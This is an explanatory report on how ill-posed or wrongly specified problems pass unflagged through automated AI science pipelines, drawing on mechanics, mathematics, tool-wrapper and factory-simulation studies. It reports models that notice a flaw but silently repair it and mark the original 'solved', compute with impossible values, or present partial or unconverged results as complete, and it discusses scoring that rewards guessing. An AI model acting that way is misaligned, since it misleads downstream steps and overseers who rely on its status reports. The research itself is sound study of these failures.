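# Consequences of unflagged ill-posed problems in automated science pipelines

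## What is an ill-posed problem, and what can an automated science pipeline do with it?

An automated science pipeline is a chain of research steps that AI agents carry out with little human help, with each step using the results of earlier ones. An agent is a language model that plans, calls tools such as a simulation package, and acts on their output over many steps. Its specification is everything that tells it what to do: the question, the data, the assumptions, the constraints and the measure of success. Both people and other agents write specifications, and both can make mistakes. For example, the numbers may contradict each other, or the data may not contain the answer. A problem is ill-posed if, as stated, it has no valid answer or more than one. A pipeline can still return an answer to such a problem.

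### From Hadamard to the looser modern sense

The term comes from mathematics. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard required of a well-posed problem that a solution exist for any data and that it be unique. In 1923 he stressed a further demand, that the solution vary continuously with the data. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, credits Richard Courant with first stating all three together. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, give them for the task of recovering an unknown u from a measurement f = Au, where A describes how the unknown produces the measurement:

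- a solution exists for every possible f;
- there is only one;
- a small change in f changes the solution only a little.

A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. A failure of continuity is easy to overlook because a solution exists and looks fine. Suppose the task is to find the slope of a measured curve between 0 and 1, and the measurement contains a small error, δ sin(2πkx). This error changes the curve by at most δ, but it changes the slope by up to 2πkδ. With δ = 0.001 and k = 1,000, an error too small to see on a plot shifts the slope by up to 6.3.

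Mathematicians usually handle ill-posed problems by adding information, for example that the solution must be smooth, and solving the amended problem. This is called regularisation. It is one kind of repair, which in this report means changing a flawed problem into a solvable one and answering that instead. Textbooks state the added assumption explicitly when they make such a repair.

People who test language models use "ill-posed" more loosely and rarely consider continuity. *Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level questions from mathematicians, applies the word to questions that are inconsistent, underspecified or otherwise without a well-defined answer. Its makers took the ill-posed questions from submissions they had rejected for these faults. They want a "diagnostic refusal", which states that the question has no well-defined answer as written and, ideally, explains why. A confident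 numerical answer counts as wrong, and so does a refusal that ignores the mathematics.

### What each step takes from the one before

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a working example of a whole pipeline, built for machine-learning research. A person names a subfield. The system generates ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and drops those too close to existing literature. It then turns the plan into code, runs it, and writes notes after each experiment in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template, section by section, and an automated reviewer grades the paper. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop, though the researchers had picked the most promising outputs at each stage by hand.

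The writing step therefore receives the original question mainly through the plan and the notes. If the plan contains an unflagged change to the question, the notes will describe a competent answer to the changed question.

Simulations of matter have the same structure, but more information can be lost between steps. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) had agents compute how fast lithium ions diffuse through a liquid electrolyte. One stage works out the composition. The next swaps hydrogen for the heavier isotope tritium, which speeds up the approach to equilibrium, and the stage after that has to restore the ordinary mass. The main run then starts from the frame whose density is closest to the recent average, and a last stage calculates the diffusivity from the recorded motion. Each hand-off, the passing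 of a result from one step, agent or tool to the next, has to include the conventions needed to interpret the numbers. For instance, the analysis depends on whether particle positions wrap around at the edge of the simulated box. The agents store such conventions in the same file as the data.

A finished report can start another study. *AgentRxiv* (2025) proposes a preprint server where automated laboratories upload their findings and retrieve and build on each other's. *Knows* (2026) points out that such systems hold claims, plans and results in structured form internally, and that some of that structure is lost when one system has to read another's prose.

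*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of these systems, names error propagation as the limitation of the sequential design, since nothing guarantees that a stage properly represents or verifies the previous stage's output. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) run a seven-stage project in two ways to separate a stage's own failures from the ones it inherits. In one, every stage builds on the system's own earlier outputs, while in the other, every stage starts from inputs that the researchers derived from a published paper.

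### One mole of gas and one number too many

Suppose a specification asks for a simulation of one mole of ideal gas in a rigid 10-litre vessel at 300 K and 5 bar. The gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T, so any three of them fix the fourth. NIST's *2018 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Constants of Physics and Chemistry* (2019) gives the gas constant R as 8.314 J/(mol K). At the specified volume, amount and temperature, the pressure is therefore 1 × 8.314 × 300 / 0.010 = 249,400 pascals, or 2.49 bar, so the gas cannot also be at 5 bar.

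The stated pressure is too high by a factor of 2.00, which suggests a slip somewhere, but nothing in the statement reveals which number is wrong. The word "rigid" is no help: it rules out a vessel that shrinks, not a person who typed the wrong volume. Setting aside any one of the four values makes the problem solvable. (The last column assumes a gas of single atoms.)

| Value set aside | Amount | Temperature | Volume | Pressure | Density | Heat needed to warm the gas by 10 K |
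| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | 1 mol | 300 K | 10 L | 2.49 bar | 0.100 mol/L | 125 J |
| Amount | 2.00 mol | 300 K | 10 L | 5 bar | 0.200 mol/L | 250 J |
| Temperature | 1 mol | 601 K | 10 L | 5 bar | 0.100 mol/L | 125 J |
| Volume | 1 mol | 300 K | 4.99 L | 5 bar | 0.200 mol/L | 125 J |

An agent that trusts the 5 bar can still make three reasonable repairs, changing the amount of gas to two moles, the temperature to 601 K or the volume to 4.99 litres. Each repair leads to a different simulation, and how much the choice matters depends on the study that follows. Two moles need twice as much heat as one for the same rise in temperature, and molecules at 601 K move 42% faster than at 300 K. The two-mole gas and the 4.99-litre gas have the same density, temperature and pressure, so choosing between them makes no difference to a study of those properties alone. The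 agent may not know which study will follow when it makes the repair.

*FlowEdit* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines conflicts of this kind. No assignment of the variables satisfies all of the problem's conditions, but smaller subsets of the conditions are consistent. A consistent subset yields its own answer if it has a unique solution and adding any other condition from the problem would create a contradiction. The gas problem has four such subsets, one per row of the table. A problem is therefore ill-posed when it has no answer as stated and its nearest solvable versions give several different answers.

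Small changes to the example produce the other kinds of ill-posed problem. If we leave out both the volume and the pressure and ask for the pressure, the problem is incomplete, and the best available answer is the formula P = 24.9/V, with P in bar and V in litres. If we supply only a log of pressures from a sealed 10-litre vessel and ask for the temperature, it cannot be determined, because the data fix the product of amount and temperature but neither one alone.

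Formal checks between steps do not necessarily help. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) divides research into 23 stages and gives each a contract that specifies required input fields and their types, expected outputs, and acceptance criteria, such as a minimum of two falsifiable hypotheses. The gas specification would satisfy any contract that checks only fields and types, because each of its four fields holds a positive number in a sensible unit. A contract would catch the flaw only if someone had written the gas law into its acceptance criteria.

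### Five responses

Faced with the gas problem, an agent can do one of five things.

- It can stop, return no simulation, and report that the four values cannot all hold.
- It can ask which value is wrong, and wait for the reply.
- It can repair the problem and say so, for example by simulating two moles with a note that the specification gave one.
- It can repair the problem silently. The simulation and the numbers are the same as before, but there is no note.
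- It can compute from the contradictory values, with one formula using some of them and the next formula using others.

The last response produces the strangest results. Dividing amount by volume gives a density of 0.100 moles per litre, while the pressure and temperature imply 0.200, and both figures can end up in the same report. The compressibility factor, PV/nRT, is exactly 1 for an ideal gas, but here it is 2.00. In real gases, a value that far above 1 indicates that the molecules repel each other strongly, so an analysis step could report a typing error as a discovery about the gas.

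A pipeline flags a flaw when it reports the flaw in a form that the next step or a person will act on. Stopping and giving a reason counts as flagging, as does asking about the flaw, provided somebody receives the message. Repairing the flaw and leaving a note counts only if the note reaches a reader who will act on it.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns rewards to a similar list of responses, for training models on problems with a missing premise. Asking for the premise earns 1.0, giving a formula that leaves the unknown as a variable earns 0.6, and declining to answer earns 0.3. A definite answer earns −0.3 if it rests on a stated assumption and −1.0 if it uses an invented value without acknowledging it. These rewards reflect a preference and were not derived from the damage each response does. Penalising a stated assumption seems harsh for science,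 where regularisation is accepted and routine, but it makes more sense in a pipeline, where the next stage may receive the number without the assumption. Giving the highest reward to asking assumes that someone is available to answer, which may not be true when a pipeline runs overnight.

Tang and colleagues object to simply rejecting ill-posed problems, because that discards what the problem statement does determine. They instead train models to list every answer consistent with it. For a human reader, that is probably the most useful reply to the gas problem. But a simulation step that takes one pressure and one temperature cannot accept four of each, so something earlier in the pipeline still has to choose one answer.

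Three of the five responses appear in replies to one question that Yang and Wang (2026) put to several models in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. A beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. Under the given loads, the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version of the question gives a gauge reading that puts the end 2.84 mm lower. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6-Astra identified the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Haiku 4.5 used the gauge reading as the displacement in its answer. Sonnet 5 also based its answer on the reading, which it took as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the question, set it aside, solved the corrected problem and marked the original "solved".

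Fable 5.1's reply is the hard one to classify, because a person who reads all of it learns about the flaw but a program that reads only the status does not. This pattern accounts for 11 of the 12 flawed problems that three recent models failed to reject.

### Loud and silent failures

Twist, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science*, call a failure loud when it is visible, as in a crash, and silent when the workflow completes although the procedure, the evidence or the claim is wrong. Park and colleagues make the same distinction and add a class of benign errors, which leave the result essentially valid. Their example is a molecular simulation for which the requested time step was 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond only wastes computing time. At 3 femtoseconds the run finishes, but its thermodynamics are wrong. At 10 it crashes. The 10-femtosecond error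 is therefore safer than the 3-femtosecond one, because somebody will notice it.

The contradiction in the gas problem tends to go unflagged. A common kind of molecular simulation holds the amount, volume and temperature fixed and computes the pressure, so it has no input for the specified 5 bar. The run finishes normally at 2.49 bar, and the conflict shows up only if a later step compares that output with the specification.

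Whether an error is silent can also depend on a single sentence in the report. In the lithium study, the written procedure required a longer simulation whenever a straight-line fit to the ions' motion fell below a set quality. Park and colleagues ran the full pipeline 30 times, and in several runs the fit fell just short. In three of these, the controlling agent extended the simulation as instructed. In three others, it reported the unconverged diffusivity with a warning that the fit was inadequate, and the researchers classed the error as benign. In one run, it reported an unconverged value without the warning, and they classed the error as silent because the user had no sign of a problem.

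### Solvable, but not the problem anyone meant

With the 5 bar removed from the specification, finding the pressure of one mole in 10 litres at 300 K is a well-posed problem, and the answer is 2.49 bar. But if the vessel in the laboratory holds 1.0 litre and somebody lost the decimal point, the true pressure is 24.9 bar. An agent can solve the stated problem perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the vessel the requester cares about.

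Flawed specifications include both ill-posed problems and solvable problems that differ from what the requester needs. Twist and colleagues collect real examples of the second kind. Google's AI co-scientist generated plausible hypotheses that did not always address its users' questions. In another system, AutoMat, an agent reproduced a published accuracy of about 0.89 using a different procedure and a different subset of the data, so checking only the final number would not have revealed the difference.

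The two cases have much the same effect on later steps, which receive a clean number that is the answer to a different question. But the flaw in the original gas problem is easier to find, because anyone who puts the four values into the gas law will see the contradiction. Finding the lost decimal point takes outside information, from the requester or from the vessel itself. A silent repair makes the first kind of flaw as hard to find as the second. If an agent changes one mole to two and passes the result on without a note, the next step receives four values that agree, and the contradiction that could have exposed the mistake is gone.

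## How does a noticed flaw fail to reach the next step?

A reply can mention a flaw in its prose but not in its status, as Fable 5.1's reply to the impossible beam problem did. Yang and Wang used that problem in a larger experiment to test whether a model that can solve an engineering problem also rejects it when one given value makes it impossible.

They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The two versions in a pair differ in a single value or assumption, and only one of them has an answer. The flawed versions come in five kinds, with six pairs of each:

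- a beam carries more load than would make it collapse;
- a gauge reading contradicts the way the end of a beam lifts off its bed;
- a curved strip, described as a snap-through switch, is too shallow to snap;
- a turbine disk spins faster than its bursting speed;
- a disk shrunk onto a shaft stays tight after a spin test that would have loosened it.

Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. For the first three kinds, a third-party structural solver also confirmed that each flawed state was impossible.

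The prompt told the model to act as an expert mechanical engineer and to end with a block of JSON, a format that programs can read field by field. It did not mention flaws. The block held the answers, the status and a one-sentence reason, which the model had to give only if the status was "cannot solve". A flawed problem counted as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or did not give a required answer.

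### Eleven repairs marked "solved"

The three recent models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, gave 90 replies to flawed problems, and 12 of these replies did not reject the problem. All 12 stated the flaw, but in 11 the model then answered a corrected problem and marked the original "solved". Eight of the 11 concern the beam on the bed, where the model set the gauge reading aside and reported that the end lifts. In two others, Opus 5 replaced a load beyond collapse with the largest load the beam could carry. In the last, Fable 5.1 treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. The twelfth reply is worse, because Opus 5 stated the flaw but calculated with the impossible load anyway, producing a number that describes no possible state of the beam.

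A program that continues from one of the beam replies receives the status "solved" and five answers: which ends lift, how much of the beam still touches the bed, the peak reaction, the largest bending moment and the uplift (3.49 mm here). These are the correct answers to the valid version, because the flawed version differs only in the gauge reading, which the model ignored. If the reason field is also blank, the answer block matches the one for the valid version apart from rounding, and no program could tell from the blocks which version the model had received.

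The repair appears in the reason field in six of the 11 replies and only in the prose around the block in the other five, so even a program that reads the whole block would miss five of the repairs. Treating any "solved" reply with a filled-in reason as suspect might help, but only if that field is usually blank in replies to valid problems.

The gauge reading is the only observation of how the loaded beam behaved. Setting it aside is sensible if somebody misread the gauge. But if the bed grips the beam, the reading is the first sign that the theory of the bed is wrong, and setting it aside means later steps never receive it.

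Yang and Wang did not run a later step, so the account of what a program would do with the block is inferred from the block's contents. The models also had no tools, and an agent that can call a structural solver might behave differently. AI raters judged whether each reply stated the flaw, and no human expert checked their judgments. The evidence for the repairs is firmer because the returned numbers match the solutions of the corrected problems.

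### How far the result extends

Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Across the 14 models, 26 replies stated the flaw without rejecting the problem. Anthropic's models gave 24 of these replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave two, and OpenAI's models gave none. The difference may not come from the models themselves, because each company's models ran inside different software with different background instructions.

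Older and smaller models tended to fail at an earlier point. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it in 21 of its 30 replies. In 14 replies, Sonnet 5 made the check that reveals the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 failures, and in five of those it returned numbers for the impossible state.

A model's skill at solving valid problems is only a rough guide to whether it will reject flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected seven. A rejection can also be worthless because it doesn't identify a flaw. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time only on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

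Models did worse on easier problems. Yang and Wang also tested 20 pairs of standard problems, each on a single topic. Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the flawed versions, GPT-6-Astra rejected 16, and Opus 5 rejected 8. The seven models that were best at solving the hard problems missed 43 of 140 flaws in the standard ones, and in 25 of those cases they neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. They missed 13 flaws in the hard problems, but each time they had at least checked or mentioned the flaw. The two sets contain different types of flaw, so the comparison is loose. One possible explanation is that a hard problem forces the model to calculate the quantity that exposes the contradiction, whereas a familiar one lets it go straight to a formula.

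Rejection rates can also change between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a fresh run that began about a day after the first round of tests. The prompts, the model's name and the software had not changed, and it still solved 28 of the 30 valid versions, against 29 before. Either Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or its behaviour varies more than the first three runs showed, so it is risky to build a pipeline around a single measurement of a model's rejection rate. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28 in its first three runs and 27 in the fresh one. Nobody classified the new replies, so it is unknown how many of the 18 in which Opus 5 failed to reject a flawed problem still mentioned the flaw.

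### A status that means "flawed"

Alongside the fresh run, Yang and Wang tried a different answer block on the same problems. The new block replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", accompanied by a list of defect types and a request for a sentence naming the flaw. The prompt still contained no instruction to check the problem. Each cell in the table gives the number from the original block first, then the number from the new one. Sonnet 5 has fewer pairs because the researchers reached a usage limit.

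| Model | Pairs | Flawed versions rejected | Valid versions solved | Pairs with both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The wording may be part of the explanation. "Cannot solve" is an odd report from a model that has just solved the corrected problem, while "flawed" lets it report the defect without denying that it found an answer. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because in most of its first-round failures Opus 4.8 did not mention the flaw at all, yet with the new block it rejected every flawed problem. The list of defect types probably prompted it to look for flaws.

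The new block made three of the four models worse at valid problems, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each raised two false alarms where they had raised none. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the incoming problems are flawed. If failing a valid problem does as much harm as missing a flawed one, Opus 4.8 benefits when more than 5/26, or 19%, of its problems are flawed, because it lost five of 30 valid problems and gained 21 flawed ones. Sonnet 5.5 lost four and gained three, so its break-even point is 4/7, or 57%. Opus 5 improved on both valid and flawed problems. These thresholds are rough because they rest on differences of a few problems, but they show that the same format change can help one model and harm another.

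### Older models on flawed mathematics

*Soohak* tests a different skill because it accepts only a diagnosis of the flaw, and its prompts offer no status to choose. Its 99 flawed questions are rejected submissions, so nobody planted the flaws. These flaws are probably closer than Yang and Wang's to the mistakes people make when writing a specification.

Eleven models answered each question three times. GLM-5 had the highest average rate of correct diagnosis, at 49.5%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 26.6% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. GLM-5 diagnosed the flaw correctly at least once in three attempts on 73.7% of the questions. Given its average, it must have diagnosed the flaw in some attempts and missed it in others on at least 36% of the questions. This instability is therefore not limited to Opus 5 or to mechanics.

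Greater mathematical ability did not necessarily make models better at diagnosing flawed problems. Gemini 3 Pro led on the benchmark's hard but valid problems with 30.4%, compared with 9.6% for GLM-5. Longer reasoning did not help much either. With more reasoning effort and a larger token budget, gpt-oss-120b raised its best-of-three score on the hard problems from 18.5% to 29.7%, but its score on the flawed ones fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

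The newer models in the mechanics test look far better by comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 diagnosed about a quarter of the flawed mathematics questions, while Opus 5.5 rejected every flawed mechanics problem. Some of the difference is surely progress, but the tests are too different to measure how much. The mechanics prompt gave models a way to decline, and the scoring didn't require them to diagnose the flaw.

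Results for gpt-oss-120b, the only model in both studies, depend heavily on the scoring rule. It averaged 43.8% on the flawed mathematics, but none of its ten rejections in mechanics would have earned a point under the same rule, because none named a flaw. It also solved none of the hard mechanics problems, so they may have been beyond its ability. For the strongest models, a different rule would have raised scores. If Yang and Wang had counted every reply that named the flaw, whatever its status, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 would each have scored 30 out of 30 in the first round instead of 27, 28 and 23. The newest models had little trouble noticing flaws in these problems and lost points because of how they reported them.

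### Why a model answers anyway

One proposed cause is how developers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that next-word training and accuracy-based tests both reward unwarranted guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with probability p of being right averages p points if it answers and none if it refuses, so answering scores higher however small p is. If a wrong answer loses c points, answering scores higher than refusing only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is one half when c is 1.

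Flawed problems strengthen this incentive. If a test's makers believe that all its problems are valid, they never give credit for "cannot solve", but they may well give credit for a repair. If the makers of a beam problem had mistyped the gauge reading and not noticed, their answer key would contain the lift-off solution, and the model that ignored the gauge without saying so would get full marks.

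When only the final answer is scored, a warning in the prose doesn't affect the score. *Soohak* grades its valid problems this way, using a language model that receives only the reference answer and the final answer taken from the reply. A model trained against such graders could learn to put its doubts in the prose and its number in the answer field, as happened in the 11 replies. This explanation is plausible but untested. The argument by Kalai and colleagues also concerns models that are unsure of the answer, whereas the model in the 11 replies had correctly identified the flaw. Their argument doesn't make the behaviour inevitable either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that some real questions can't be answered by any model, however capable, but points out that a model can abstain.

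Yang and Wang mention another explanation, that models comply with illogical requests they know to be wrong, and that some refuse more often when a prompt explicitly allows it. The jump in rejections with the "flawed" status fits this explanation as well as it fits the one about scoring, and their experiment could not separate the two. It does show that the habit is easy to change, whatever training produced it. In a smaller trial, five Anthropic models rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems without an instruction to check the problem first and 43 with one, though the status options were the same.

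Another suggestion is that developers tell models to carry on without comment when no user is present. The first version of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the May 2024 *Model Spec*, came close to such an instruction. It had a setting for interactive use that allowed the model to be talkative and ask clarifying questions. When the setting was off, the model was to output only the requested content, which would seem to exclude an unrequested warning about the question.

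Later versions of the Model Spec moved away from this. The February 2025 version included a guideline that models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told agents to consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 18, 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

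OpenAI's rules cannot explain the 11 replies, because Anthropic's models gave them. OpenAI's three newest models in the test rejected 89 of 90 flawed problems. A rule about stating assumptions might not have prevented the replies either, since a model can comply by stating its assumption in the prose and still return "solved". As in a pipeline that runs overnight, the model in the experiment had nobody to ask. It could send only one reply, with one of two statuses, and neither status let it ask which value was wrong.

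### Warnings that the tools drop

A warning can also be lost before it reaches the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases and software. Requests there pass through several layers. The agent calls a wrapper, which is code that queries the database's programming interface (API) and returns some or all of the reply.

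An AI agent first compared the documentation, website, API and wrapper of each resource and listed places where information might go missing. The researchers then had an agent run ordinary scientific queries that involved those places. Two researchers checked 198 test cases from 15 resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures. In each failure, the call appeared to succeed, but information or functionality was missing or the agent misread the result. They traced 52 of the failures to the API and 25 to the wrapper. The researchers stress that 91 out of 198 is not an estimate of how often tool calls go wrong, because the test cases targeted suspected weaknesses.

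Missing data or fields were the most common problem, and the missing fields were often the ones that tell a reader how far to trust the rest:

- BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, supplies measures of each genome's completeness, contamination and overall quality. The wrapper leaves out all three, so the agent cannot tell a contaminated genome from a clean one.
- ClinVar collects laboratories' reports on genetic variants, and its website marks which reports count towards the overall classification of a variant. The wrapper drops the mark.
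- Expression Atlas returned measurements of gene activity without saying which of two common units they were in.
- ClinicalTrials.gov states on its website when a trial has posted no results. The wrapper reports a successful call and an empty list of outcomes.

An agent can make a gap in its data worse by presenting a partial result as complete. The search tool for EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 records. If the agent describes these as "the records", it implies that none are missing. Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification. They also noticed that the agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a result might be incomplete.

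In a few cases, the agent had the number it needed but misread it. ChIP-Atlas, a database of places where proteins bind to DNA, gives each site a score of −10 log₁₀ q, where q measures the risk that the site is a false positive. A score of 500 therefore means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. The agent mistook the score for a raw count. The documentation defined the score, but the definition was not included with the number.

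These losses concern the quality and meaning of data, and neither study tested how far a note about a repaired problem gets along a chain of agents. But such a note would have to pass through the same kind of interfaces, and each would need a field for it. Even then, the note might not arrive, because agents also leave data problems they have recognised out of their own conclusions. Without the fields, a more careful agent is of limited help. The BV-BRC wrapper's reply omits the contamination figure, so the agent would have to suspect the omission and query the database directly.

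## What happens when an agent simulates a wrongly specified system?

A simulator uses its input to calculate how a system behaves. It usually can't check that input against the original request, so if the input describes the wrong system, the run still finishes normally and the results look ordinary. The mistake may lie in the request, in the agent's translation of it into a model, or in the simulator itself. A more careful agent can avoid its own mistakes, but it may be unable to resolve a mistake in the request without asking the requester.

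### Thirty factory models that ran and were wrong

In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tested how well agents build models of factories. They developed SimuLean, an open-source simulator that an agent operates through commands such as adding a machine or connecting it to a queue. The simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as from a part's arrival to the end of its processing, and records how long parts wait and how busy each machine is.

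The researchers wrote 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to production lines based on published data, and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each attempt ran in a fresh session with the task text as the only message and no person to consult. A separate program ran the finished model and compared it with a reference model the researchers wrote. To count as valid, a model had to match the reference within 5% on throughput and utilisation (the share of time a machine or worker is busy), and within 15% on queue lengths and waiting times.

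Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model. Six ran out of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The other 30 ended in silent errors, and no attempt failed because its model would not build or run.

| Silent error | Attempts | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 | Agent |
| Demand doubled a second time | 9 | Request |
| Times in the wrong unit | 3 | Agent |
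| Priority rule added that the task did not contain | 2 | Agent |
| Forklift handling that differed from the task | 1 | Agent |

The nine errors over demand come from one task, which supplied a factory model and stated that "demand has doubled". The factory model already included the doubled demand, but all nine attempts doubled it again and so simulated four times the original demand. The wording fits both readings, and a person might well have made the same choice. Running the task again would not have helped, because two different AI models made the same choice every time.

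No agent asked a question in any of the 243 attempts, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the sessions were not interactive and nobody would have answered. The agents did report their assumptions, and a requester who read that the agent had doubled the demand could have spotted the mistake. The scoring did not include these reports, so an error counts as silent in this study even if the agent mentioned the assumption behind it. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest having the agent list a request's ambiguities before it builds anything, but they did not test this.

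The operator error is the agents' fault, although the simulator made it easy to make. In SimuLean, a break applies to a station, not to the person working there. The agents stopped the stations for the break but left the operator assigned to a half-finished part, so the simulator recorded the break as work. Utilisation came out at 0.94 instead of 0.88, while throughput and queue lengths were correct. Opus 5.5 avoided the error in all three attempts when it wrote the same model from scratch with SimPy, a Python library for this kind of simulation. But the SimPy instructions also defined "busy" as working on a part, which the original task did not, and that definition may have been enough to prevent the error.

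### Why a model of the wrong factory passes

SimuLean has a gate that builds each model and runs it briefly to see whether it crashes or gets stuck. The gate was active in 216 attempts and stopped none of them. In a separate test, it caught four of 45 defects planted in correct models, and all four were missing connections that stopped a production line. The gate doesn't catch a wrong route, unit or capacity because a model with one of these errors still runs.

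They also wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour, such as whether parts reach the end of the line and whether any vanish on the way. These flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and 21 of the 207 valid models, so more than half of the flags were false alarms. The 16 detections also overstate how well the checks find errors. Fifteen were the operator error, which the researchers already knew about when they wrote the checks. A single check caught all fifteen by looking for workers who were busy while their station was stopped. The other detection was a model with the wrong time unit, which failed a check only because the test run was short. The checks never identified the doubled demand, the added rule, the forklift error or the wrong units as the problem.

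One of the checks is Little's law, under which the average number of parts in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Suppose a machine can process an average of 10 parts an hour, and demand has already doubled from 2 parts an hour to 4. If arrivals are random and processing times follow an exponential distribution, the system holds an average of 0.67 parts, and each spends an average of 10 minutes there. If an agent doubles the demand again, to 8 parts an hour, the averages become 4 parts and 30 minutes. Both sets of results satisfy Little's law, so this check would not detect the extra doubling.

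| Demand | Average time in system | Demand × time | Average number in system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 per hour (correct) | 1/6 hour | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 per hour (doubled again) | 1/2 hour | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, Little's law holds exactly, no parts vanish, and the machine stays within its capacity. These checks compare the model's outputs with one another, and all of the outputs follow from the same wrong demand.

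Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira conclude that only a check against the specification can reveal such errors. This is right for the wrong units and the added rule, since the task gave the units and contained no such rule, but it is doubtful for the doubled demand. A checker that read "demand has doubled" could easily look for a doubling in the agent's work, find one and approve it. The reference model exposed this error because the people who built it knew what they had meant by the phrase.

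When the request is clear, comparing the input file with it can be enough to catch the error. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes agents that prepare simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. One request was to inject 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The agents' input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection. The simulator's mass check still passed, because it compares the increase in stored gas with the amount injected in the simulation, and both were too large. The request implies a total of 252 million kg. Injecting 5 kg per second for the whole period would store 1.58 billion kg, more than six times as much.

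The researchers then had ordinary code write the injection schedule and compare the input file with the request. Five complete runs passed all the checks. This worked because the request gave a rate and a stopping time that code could look up.

### A crane in the wrong place

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also gave the agents a much larger job, modelling a workshop that welds joints for the steel bases of offshore wind turbines. Each base, called a jacket, needs 12 joints. The workshop has five bays, four overhead cranes, a welding robot and 13 operators. An earlier study had modelled the workshop in FlexSim, a commercial package, and Pernas-Álvarez co-authored that model. The agents received a specification of about 2,400 words written from the FlexSim model.

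The specification repeated a mistake from the FlexSim model. While workers fitted short pipes onto a main pipe in the assembly bay, the model kept the crane in the cutting bay occupied instead of the one in the assembly bay.

Opus 5.5 modeled the workshop nine times from this specification, six times in SimuLean and three in SimPy. Every model was internally consistent, and the busy hours of the welder, the robot and the cutting station matched the original data. The three SimPy programs agreed closely but were each about 6% slower than the published model. One agent's slip would not explain a gap that appeared in three separately written programs. Examining the FlexSim model stage by stage then revealed the crane error.

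| Model | Working days per jacket, before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert model in FlexSim | 4.84 | 4.98 |
| Three SimPy programs | 5.11–5.14 | 5.00 |
| Six SimuLean models | 4.86–5.12 | 4.96–5.00 |

The agents built nine new models from the corrected specification, and all of them came within 0.4% of the corrected FlexSim result.

The change from 4.84 to 4.98 days is only 3%, but the target was one jacket per week. At 4.84 days, the workshop appears to meet the target with a little to spare. After the correction, it is right at the limit and meets the target in only about half of the simulated runs. The wrong rule, which kept the cutting station's crane occupied when it should have been free, also led the agent in one early run to identify that station and its crane as the bottleneck. A plant manager who acted on this finding might have spent money on a problem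 that came at least partly from the specification.

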